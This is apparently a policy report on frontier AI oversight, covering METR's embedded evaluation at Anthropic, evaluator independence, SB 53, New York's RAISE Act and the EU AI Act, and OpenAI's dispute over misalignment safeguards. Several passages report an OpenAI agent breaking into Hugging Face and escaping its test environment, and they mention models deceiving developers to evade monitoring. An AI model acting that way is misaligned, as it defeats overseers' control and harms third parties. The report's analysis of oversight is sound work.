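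Readers of the public report see much less of the evidence than METR did. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether a finding depended on them. So outsiders can examine the trend in test scores but have to trust METR on much of the explanation. They have some reason to, since METR takes no money from Anthropic and published a conclusion that was uncomfortable for a company preparing to sell shares. But METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence, and outsiders can't judge who was right.

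METR's report may still have influenced Anthropic's disclosures. Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. The company had already planned to publish its own analysis, so the timing doesn't prove that METR's report prompted the filing.

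METR has also changed a developer's position before. It reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using non-public material and found that the evidence did not adequately support one conclusion about risk. METR (2026) then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the company's report, with an appendix on the differences between the two versions.

### The developers' case for limits

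Developers have good reasons to restrict some access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favours deep access, warns that such access could expose valuable or security-critical material to leaks, theft or sabotage. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

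This is a strong argument for controlling how evaluators work, but a weaker one for keeping them out, because an evaluator can study a model on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. The pilot at OpenAI worked this way, and Casper and colleagues had already proposed similar safeguards to keep the risks of deeper audits small.

Companies also worry that evaluators will pass trade secrets to rivals. Two remedies under discussion in October were to have company employees watch the evaluators and to bar anyone from working inside two developers at the same time. An observer may protect secrets but would also discourage staff from speaking openly, and METR wants private interviews. Limiting who can see the information within the evaluator's organisation seems a better solution. At METR, researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

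Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a different reason for the redactions in the November report. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

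The roadmap argument is plausible, but it applies only to publication. Anthropic could give the full report to a regulator or a congressional committee without giving it to competitors, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena it. Officials could then check METR's reasoning and the redactions, though some leaks would be likely. At present, Anthropic decides which information is too dangerous to publish, and it has a commercial interest in secrecy.

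### Who pays evaluators and how many there are

Outside evaluators depend on developers even when developers don't pay them. METR states in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models). It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR is therefore largely independent financially, but a developer that disliked a report could decline to renew its access, and METR would find it hard to do the same work without it.

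Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they evaluate. Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators have no financial dependence on it, unless Anthropic can show that it does not affect Faculty's work. Goodfire is a commercial company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work, which may still be valuable to OpenAI but gives the public less independent information.

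Developers also choose their evaluators, so a harsh reviewer can lose future work without anyone cancelling a contract. Public funding alone would not fix this. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluators, as the EU AI Office can when it appoints experts.

The shortage of qualified people makes that harder. METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, partners with UK AISI, and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. If five developers each took a team of six evaluators and no evaluator could work inside two companies, the teams would need 30 people with rare skills, plus cover for holidays and resignations.

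METR's team of six may also be too small for even one company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compares the team with the larger groups of examiners that work inside big banks, and expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A security consultant has some interest in recommending more auditors, but the evidence from OpenAI supports his concern.

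Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days in total to examine the Hugging Face incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But OpenAI had given them more records than three people could read in the time it allowed, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt later said that the agents' work was often missing key details, overconfident or wrong.

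## Agreeing on what risk management requires in practice

An evaluator with full access to a company still has to judge whether it manages its risks well enough. Two competent evaluators with the same access and guidance should reach roughly the same verdict. If they don't, developers cannot know in advance what a rule requires, and a regulator will struggle to prove that anyone has broken it.

### Where general agreement runs out

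Most accounts of risk management for frontier AI include the same steps. A developer identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each harm is, and sets thresholds at which it must act. It then adds safeguards, monitors whether they work, and makes named people responsible for the decisions. Disagreement mostly begins when someone has to specify the details of these steps.

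| Step | What most people accept | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks belongs on the list | Whether manipulation, loss of control and nuclear weapons do too |
| Analyse | Developers should test models for dangerous abilities | How much real harm a test result predicts |
| Set thresholds | Some risks are too high to accept | How high, in numbers |
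| Mitigate | More dangerous models need stronger safeguards | Which safeguards, and how reliable they must be |
| Monitor | Checks should continue after release | Which events are serious enough to report |
| Assign responsibility | Senior people should approve risky decisions | Who can overrule them |

Disagreements about which risks to manage are at least easy to see, because anyone can compare developers' lists. Google DeepMind tracks manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and hacking. Cohere, a smaller developer, leaves out nuclear risks and AI systems that act or copy themselves without human direction, because it considers research on them still immature.

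Disagreements about thresholds are more serious and much harder to see. Suppose one company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model contributes to a billion-dollar cyberattack. It can use that figure to work out which test score should trigger action and what share of attempted attacks its safeguards must block. A second company that accepts a 1 in 100 chance could run the same tests and release a model that the first would hold back. If both promise only to keep risk "acceptable", outsiders cannot tell that their thresholds differ.

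Developers mostly make vague promises about managing risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and every company got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk, linking it to a model's capabilities and choosing safeguards to match. The later steps depend on defining acceptable risk, because nobody can judge whether a safeguard is sufficient without knowing how much risk is acceptable.

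Even defined terms can mislead, because documents set different thresholds for similar terms. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be far above the legal threshold but below OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set a high threshold to give the worst risks due attention, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

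### How three sets of rules define a dangerous model

Legislators have settled some of these questions by writing definitions. The text of California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), closely resembles that of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The EU instead sets duties in its AI Act and describes one way to meet them in a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety and security chapter of this code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET notes that companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

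| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption that the model is covered |
| Company size for the full duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue | No revenue threshold |
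| Term for severe risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same | No figure; a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society |
| Kinds of risk | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evading control | The same | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
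| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Effective | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The Californian penalty appears in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act this year to align it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

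The California and New York laws still differ in some ways after being aligned. A large developer in California must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as thresholds and third-party assessment. In New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. A page of general principles might therefore satisfy California's law but violate New York's. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one happened.

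Europe's computing threshold is ten times lower. The code's drafters had assumed in *AI Act Documents* that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the duties on systemic risk. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. One provider can have several models, so the two figures may be compatible. Still, a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, including some well behind the frontier.

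The EU also counts manipulation as a systemic risk. A model that helped to swing an election could pose a systemic risk in the EU but not a catastrophic risk in California, because nobody would have died and no property would have been damaged. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both sets of rules, covers manipulation but calls its approach "exploratory". It also gives the American threshold as more than 50 deaths, leaving out the serious injuries that the laws also count. OpenAI presents this as one example of the risks it covers, so it may not intend a narrower definition.

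Even when a definition includes numbers, it can be unclear how it applies to real events. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, many people would have called it a loss of control. But under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also be reportable, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The limits of SB 53 may be one reason the state's lawsuit in November relied on older laws.

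### Merging 7,000 recommendations

If experts already agreed on good practice, their guidance documents should largely repeat one another. In *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025) combined more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into one framework for organisations that use AI. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”*, the framework has 258 recommendations, covering governance, safety, cybersecurity, privacy, and incident detection and response.

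On average, there are about 27 original practices for each final recommendation. This suggests a lot of overlap, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because merging differently worded practices requires someone to decide that they mean the same thing. "Test models before deployment" and "evaluate systems for safety prior to release" would merge easily, although one organisation might run an afternoon of automated tests and the other might hire outside experts for two months. The average also doesn't show how many of the 52 reports support any particular recommendation.

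CSET's follow-up, *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, gathers more than 1,200 resources to connect the 258 recommendations with techniques and tools. An organisation with only the recommendations would know in outline what to do but would still have to choose among many ways of doing it. Two organisations could therefore follow the same framework in good faith and end up with quite different safeguards.

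### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, looked at what frontier developers have promised. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary), giving 780 scores in all. One researcher scored three of the headings, a second scored the fourth, and two others then reviewed everything.

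Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Heading | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
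| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Median scores are poor in every area, but the best existing practices are stronger in some areas than in others. A company that wanted to improve its governance could mostly copy its competitors. Anthropic, for example, scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. On analysis and thresholds, a company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would still score only 39 per cent. In this area the industry probably lacks methods as well as willingness, which fits the complaint in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

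Discretionary language lowered many scores. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate", so outsiders can hardly tell when they have broken a commitment. Some commitments also weakened over time. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability.

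The scores warrant some caution. The criteria come from a framework that SaferAI staff helped to develop, and the researchers describe it as aspirational. They scored published promises, so a company that manages risk carefully but publishes a short document scores badly. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 to write its own framework, which came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

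Other assessors have ranked the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Much of the difference between the two assessments arises because the scorecard covers more than written frameworks, but a legislator who asks which company manages risk better will get an answer that depends on the assessor.

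The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Companies also now publish separate documents to comply with the law, so a low score on an old framework is a poor guide to whether a company complies today.

### Two readings of one table at OpenAI

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so ambiguous wording in a framework can become a legal problem. This happened within weeks of the law taking effect.

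On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. For that rating, a table in the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken its framework and California's SB 53.

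OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its argument depends on the next column of the same table, which describes the risk of a model bypassing OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI conceded that its wording "is ambiguous" and said it had always meant both conditions to apply.

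The Midas Project's reading fits the text better because the column of required safeguards has no condition about autonomy, and companies normally put conditions next to the duties they limit. But OpenAI's reading better matches the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape its controls. A second table requires a report on misalignment when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. This rule does not settle which reading is right. On the Midas Project's reading, it would add little for cybersecurity but would still matter for biological weapons and AI self-improvement.

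There is independent evidence that the text was unclear. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which discussed the new version before the dispute, concluded that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. Its author regards OpenAI as very untrustworthy on safety and had no reason to help the company. But if an outside reader could spot the ambiguity, OpenAI could have fixed it before the release. The Midas Project made the same complaint. Nathan Calvin of Encode went further and said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

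Even if everyone adopted OpenAI's reading, they would still have to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. In the same document, it described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI's testers saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI's definition requires that the model be able to run a serious attack alone, and neither observation proves that it could.

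OpenAI also treated uncertainty in two different ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The company's framework has no general rule about which way to err, which probably matters more than the wording of the table.

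OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. The company had either done more than its binding promise required or fallen short of it, depending on how the promise was read.

A court would also have to consider that OpenAI identifies its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for SB 53, and describes the Preparedness Framework as a separate document that sometimes goes beyond the law. If the Frontier Governance Framework was already in force in February, breaking the Preparedness Framework might not have broken SB 53, though a misleading public statement about risk still could have. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

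In July, after the Hugging Face hack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. By then the argument was about a model that had escaped from its test environment, so the ambiguous sentence mattered much more.

### Missing standards and Europe's postponed rules

In the EU, a similar gap between general duties and agreed methods helped to delay the AI Act's strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or operate in medical devices. These rules include requirements for data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The European Commission originally expected most of them to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027.

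The Act does not specify how robust a system must be or how to measure robustness. Technical standards were supposed to do that, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were due to finish the standards by April 2025 but missed the deadline. Without them, each company would have had to guess how robust was robust enough, and authorities in 27 countries could have judged those guesses differently.

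In November 2025, the Commission gave this as a main reason for proposing a delay, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than the old ones.

The rival explanation is lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a postponement four months later. The final law also contains changes that missing standards cannot explain. European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products that other EU laws already regulate, partly to "minimise administrative burden". And where the Commission had first wanted to link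 the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other guidance, the final version has fixed dates, so companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner. (Fixed dates also give everyone more certainty, so this change is not strong evidence of industry influence.)

Other parts of the same law suggest that industry didn't simply get its way. The law added two new prohibitions and gave the EU AI Office more enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the legislature's reasons. Stronger evidence is that the rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule in August 2026, even though they cover some of the richest companies in the world, which also lobby. One important difference is that these rules had a finished code of practice, while the high-risk rules had no finished standards.

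That comparison makes missing standards the better explanation for why Europe postponed one set of rules and not the other. The comparison is imperfect, because the general-purpose rules were already in force and only their enforcement was still to come. Lobbying better explains the reduced burdens that came with the delay, and may have affected its length. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since companies sit on the committees that write standards and can credibly cite an unfinished standard as a reason for more time.

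### Testing whether two assessors agree

An analyst can test whether people understand guidance in the same way before any lawsuit arises. One inexpensive method is to give two assessors the same guidance and the same cases, have each decide separately whether the company in each case meets the requirement, and compare their answers. The cases could be paragraphs from real safety frameworks or invented situations.

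The raw share of matching answers is misleading, because two people who guessed would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic from psychology, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the assessors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one says yes. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose the results for 50 cases are these:

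| | Second assessor: meets it | Second assessor: falls short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: meets it | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First assessor: falls short | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The assessors agree on 20 + 15 = 35 of the 50 cases, so pₒ = 35/50 = 0.7. The first says yes in 50 per cent of cases and the second in 60 per cent. By chance, both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of cases and both would say no in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so pₑ = 0.5. Then κ = (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Although the assessors agree on 70 per cent of cases, with this guidance they get only 40 per cent of the way from chance to full agreement, which is too low for a rule that carries million-dollar fines.

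Fifty cases also give only a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval around that 0.4 runs from about 0.15 to 0.65, and with 200 cases it would still run from roughly 0.27 to 0.53. κ can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. If both assessors say yes 90 per cent of the time, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 86 per cent gives a κ of only 0.22. It is therefore best to report both κ and the raw agreement rate, and to choose a mixture of easy and difficult cases. For graded scores like SaferAI's, weighted κ treats a disagreement between 25 and 50 per cent as less serious than one between 0 and 100 per cent.

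Assessors must not discuss their scores until they have all finished scoring. Stelling and colleagues reviewed their scores together and revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores fairer, but it also means nobody knows whether a new team using the same criteria would independently reach the same scores. The study gives no agreement statistic. Because the criteria and the frameworks are public, another group could rescore a sample of the 780 judgements without seeing the original scores.

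Knowing what assessors disagree about is usually more useful than knowing how often they disagree. If most of the disagreements involve one phrase, the drafters can define it. If the assessors read the phrase the same way but make different guesses about the facts, they need better evidence or access. For example, OpenAI's readers in 2025 would very likely have disagreed about whether a model with High cyber capability but no proven autonomy required misalignment safeguards. Clarifying the wording then would have taken the company almost no effort.

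Perfect agreement is unrealistic. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.3-Codex report that experts may disagree about borderline hacking requests even with a shared list of categories, and that training reduces such disagreement but does not eliminate it. A high κ also does not show that the guidance is right, because two assessors from the same firm may share a mistaken habit.

### Agreeing on actions without agreeing on reasons

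Requiring a shared understanding of risk may demand too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people with very different principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and that societies function partly because they leave deeper disagreements unresolved. In AI policy, for example, someone who fears that a model will escape its developers and someone who fears that criminals will steal it can both support securing its weights. Making them settle which danger is real could destroy a useful alliance.

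Sunstein is right that people can agree on guidance for different reasons, but they still need to apply it in the same way. Many AI rules rest on a general principle that nearly everyone endorses, such as that dangerous models need adequate safeguards, but people disagree about how it applies to particular cases. Sunstein recognised this kind of agreement too, and gave constitutions as an example, since people can accept a right to free speech while disagreeing about what it protects. Courts work out what a constitution means over decades, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to write its main rules.

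New cases also make it harder to avoid discussing the reasons for a requirement. OpenAI could settle on a safeguard in its table for High cyber capability without deciding whether it feared the hacking skill itself or its combination with autonomy. But when a model had, in OpenAI's view, the skill without the autonomy, whether the safeguard should apply depended on its purpose. Frontier AI produces such cases more often than most fields, so it is worth stating each requirement's purpose briefly beside it, even though doing so may cause argument.

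### Agreeing too early on the wrong method

A more worrying objection is that people might agree on a bad method and then be unable to change it. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations dates from 2023. Bertuzzi reports that by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Once companies have planned around a number, changing it helps some and hurts others, so leaving it alone is easier.

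Weak practices can become fixed when rules rely on industry consensus. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the typical framework deserves a score of only 18 per cent, a consensus among developers could preserve their current weak practices. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge their own risks relative to competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any one company looking irresponsible. The EU code avoids some of this danger because, in CSET's view, its safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

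The danger is greatest for analysis and thresholds, where even the best methods are immature. It is much smaller for matters such as when the deadline for an incident report starts to run, whether serious injuries count alongside deaths, or who must sign a decision. Drafters can settle those now and change them later with little loss. For capability tests and computing thresholds, they can agree on how to report results and set a date for revising the method. California's SB 53 includes a modest form of scheduled review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, though only the legislature can change them.

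## What to do when a condition is missing

Proposals often fall somewhat short of all three conditions, with slightly too few votes and staff and some terms that people read differently. Few fail one condition completely and meet the other two. Anyone trying to rescue a proposal has to know how its shortfalls combine before deciding which one to work on.

### How small shortfalls add up

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points in the Oakland programme. Several participants had to consent at many of them, so the programme depended on 70 separate agreements. If each agreement has a 95 per cent chance of being reached, independently of the others, the chance of reaching all 70 is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3 per cent. With only 14 such agreements, the chance is already below half. Even if each of the 70 has a 99 per cent chance, the chance of reaching them all is only about half.

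If that were right, hardly any federal programme would work. Bowen replied in 1982 that agreements are not independent and that people who want a programme to succeed can improve its odds. They can ask again after a refusal, bundle several approvals into one package, start a bandwagon in which each agreement makes the next more likely, or simplify the policy so that it needs fewer agreements. The table applies each tactic to the same 70 agreements, using illustrative figures.

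| Tactic | Calculation | Chance that everything succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95⁷⁰ | 3% |
| Ask once more after each refusal | (1 − 0.05²)⁷⁰ | 84% |
| Bundle the agreements into ten packages, each with a 95% chance | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| Start a bandwagon: ten agreements at 95%, then sixty at 99.5% | 0.95¹⁰ × 0.995⁶⁰ | 44% |
| Cut the policy down to 20 agreements | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |

Persistence looks by far the best tactic if a second request is as likely to succeed as the first, as the calculation assumes. That may be true of an office that missed a deadline, but a committee chair who opposes the bill on principle will refuse again. Packages have a similar problem, since each one gives people more to object to.

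Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the argument and found no empirical basis for the probabilities. Alexander also concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation, and that success may require organisations to depend on each other. So the arithmetic is useful for comparing tactics, but not for forecasting whether a particular law will work.

The same method helps with the three conditions. Suppose an analyst gives a proposal a 0.6 chance of enough political will, 0.5 of enough institutional support and 0.7 of enough shared understanding. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. If they tend to occur together, the chance is higher, but it cannot exceed 0.5, the chance of the least likely condition. It could also be zero, because the chances of failure (0.4, 0.5 and 0.3) add up to more than 1,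 so at least one condition might be missing in every case.

| Improvement | Chance if independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Political will rises to 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.5 |
| Institutional support rises to 0.6 | 0.252 | 0.6 |
| Shared understanding rises to 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Improving the weakest condition helps most in both columns. But if the conditions are independent, the advantage is so small that the choice should usually depend on how much effort each improvement takes. Clarifying a definition might take a week of drafting, while hiring 40 specialists takes years. If the same effort would raise shared understanding by 0.2 or institutional support by 0.1, clarifying the definition is the better choice, because it raises the chance of success to 0.27.

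When the conditions are closely linked, the easiest improvement may achieve nothing until someone fixes the weakest condition. Political will and institutional support are often linked in this way. But building political will can reduce shared understanding, because one way to gain votes for a proposal is to write it less clearly.

### Vague wording wins votes and moves the dispute

In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), the political scientist Richard Matland tried to reconcile the top-down and bottom-up schools. His model classifies policies by how ambiguous their goals and methods are and how much conflict they cause. Conflict exists when two or more organisations see a policy as relevant to their interests but have incompatible views of it. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle,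 2021) describes the four resulting types. The AI examples are this report's additions.

| Ambiguity | Conflict | Type of implementation | What mostly decides the result | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Administrative | Whether the authority has information, resources and sanctions | A deadline for incident reports that companies accept |
| Low | High | Political | Who has more power | A duty to be able to shut a model down |
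| High | Low | Experimental | Who takes part, and local circumstances | Companies' early safety frameworks |
| High | High | Symbolic | The strength of local coalitions | A disputed duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" |

Matland regarded both scales as continuous, so a policy can lie between two types. The table also implies that different types need different remedies. More staff will help with administrative implementation but won't settle a political fight over a rule that everyone understands.

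The model implies a trade-off for anyone drafting a bill. According to *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics*, a commentary on health policy, politicians often adopt ambiguous policies to appeal to conflicting groups, and may leave out effective measures that would arouse opposition. Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), in *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail*, a study of Greek higher education, point out that ambiguity leaves the people who implement a law room to interpret it. The dispute therefore moves from the legislature to an agency, where fewer voters are watching and, if Culpepper is right about quiet politics, companies do better.

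Suppose vaguer wording raises political will in the worked case from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers shared understanding from 0.7 to 0.5. With institutional support still at 0.5, the combined chance falls from 0.21 to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. The sponsor gets a law, but it is slightly less likely to lead to a working policy.

Vagueness in a policy does less harm when people broadly agree on its goal, because different offices can try different methods and learn from the results. Garashi and colleagues studied a policy with such a goal, the monitoring of drug side effects. They interviewed 56 people, mostly from pharmaceutical companies, in Jordan, Oman and Kuwait, where each national centre had about five staff and no dedicated budget. Most interviewees in Jordan and Oman found the policy clear. In Kuwait, all the interviewees from the regulator did, but many from the companies did not.

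The researchers credit the clarity in Jordan and Oman to training, guidance from decision makers, early involvement of the companies and a plan with dates. The three countries differed in other ways, and interviews measure perceptions rather than results. Still, a regulator who wants to know whether guidance is clear should ask the people who have to follow it.

### Six ways to respond

A sponsor who narrows a proposal gives up some of its benefit for a better chance of getting the rest. Suppose the broad version in the worked case has a 0.21 chance of being carried out, and a narrower version raises the probabilities of the three conditions to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. The narrower version then has a chance of about 0.45, and its expected benefit is higher if it keeps at least 47 per cent of the broad version's benefit (0.21 ÷ 0.448). However, opponents may object most to the part that would have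 changed their behaviour, and removing it could leave a proposal that passes easily but achieves little.

Phasing in the duties keeps the full proposal but gives everyone time to prepare. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose a plan for governing language models that starts with two years of pilot projects and voluntary cooperation. Mandatory rules for high-risk uses follow in years three and four, and rules for medium-risk uses in years five and six. Sahoo and Chhawacharia argue that regulators learn by doing, that early successes attract support, and that companies resist less once compliance brings a competitive advantage. They also concede that the plan assumes institutions will be willing to adopt it, a condition that may itself be missing.

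Two years of voluntary cooperation is a long time when companies replace their best models within months. A distant start date also gives opponents more time to repeal the law before anyone has benefited from it. It is safer to start some duties at once and delay only those that depend on something not yet in place. Illinois did roughly this with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but annual independent audits begin only in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*. That gives the small auditing market about a year and a half to grow.

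Building capacity first produces trained staff and good tests, which are useful whichever law eventually passes. It suits a government that is willing to spend money but hasn't agreed on a rule. But an office without legal duties is easy to ignore or underfund, as happened to CAISI in 2026, and legislators may reasonably ask why they should fund inspectors before there are rules to enforce.

When new legislation has no chance of passing, officials can use existing laws. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, one of the five proposals that Narayanan and colleagues examined, asks federal agencies to enforce anti-discrimination, consumer protection and competition laws against AI companies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI tests this approach. But these laws mostly work after something has gone wrong, and a court cannot easily use them to require regular audits and incident reports across a whole industry.

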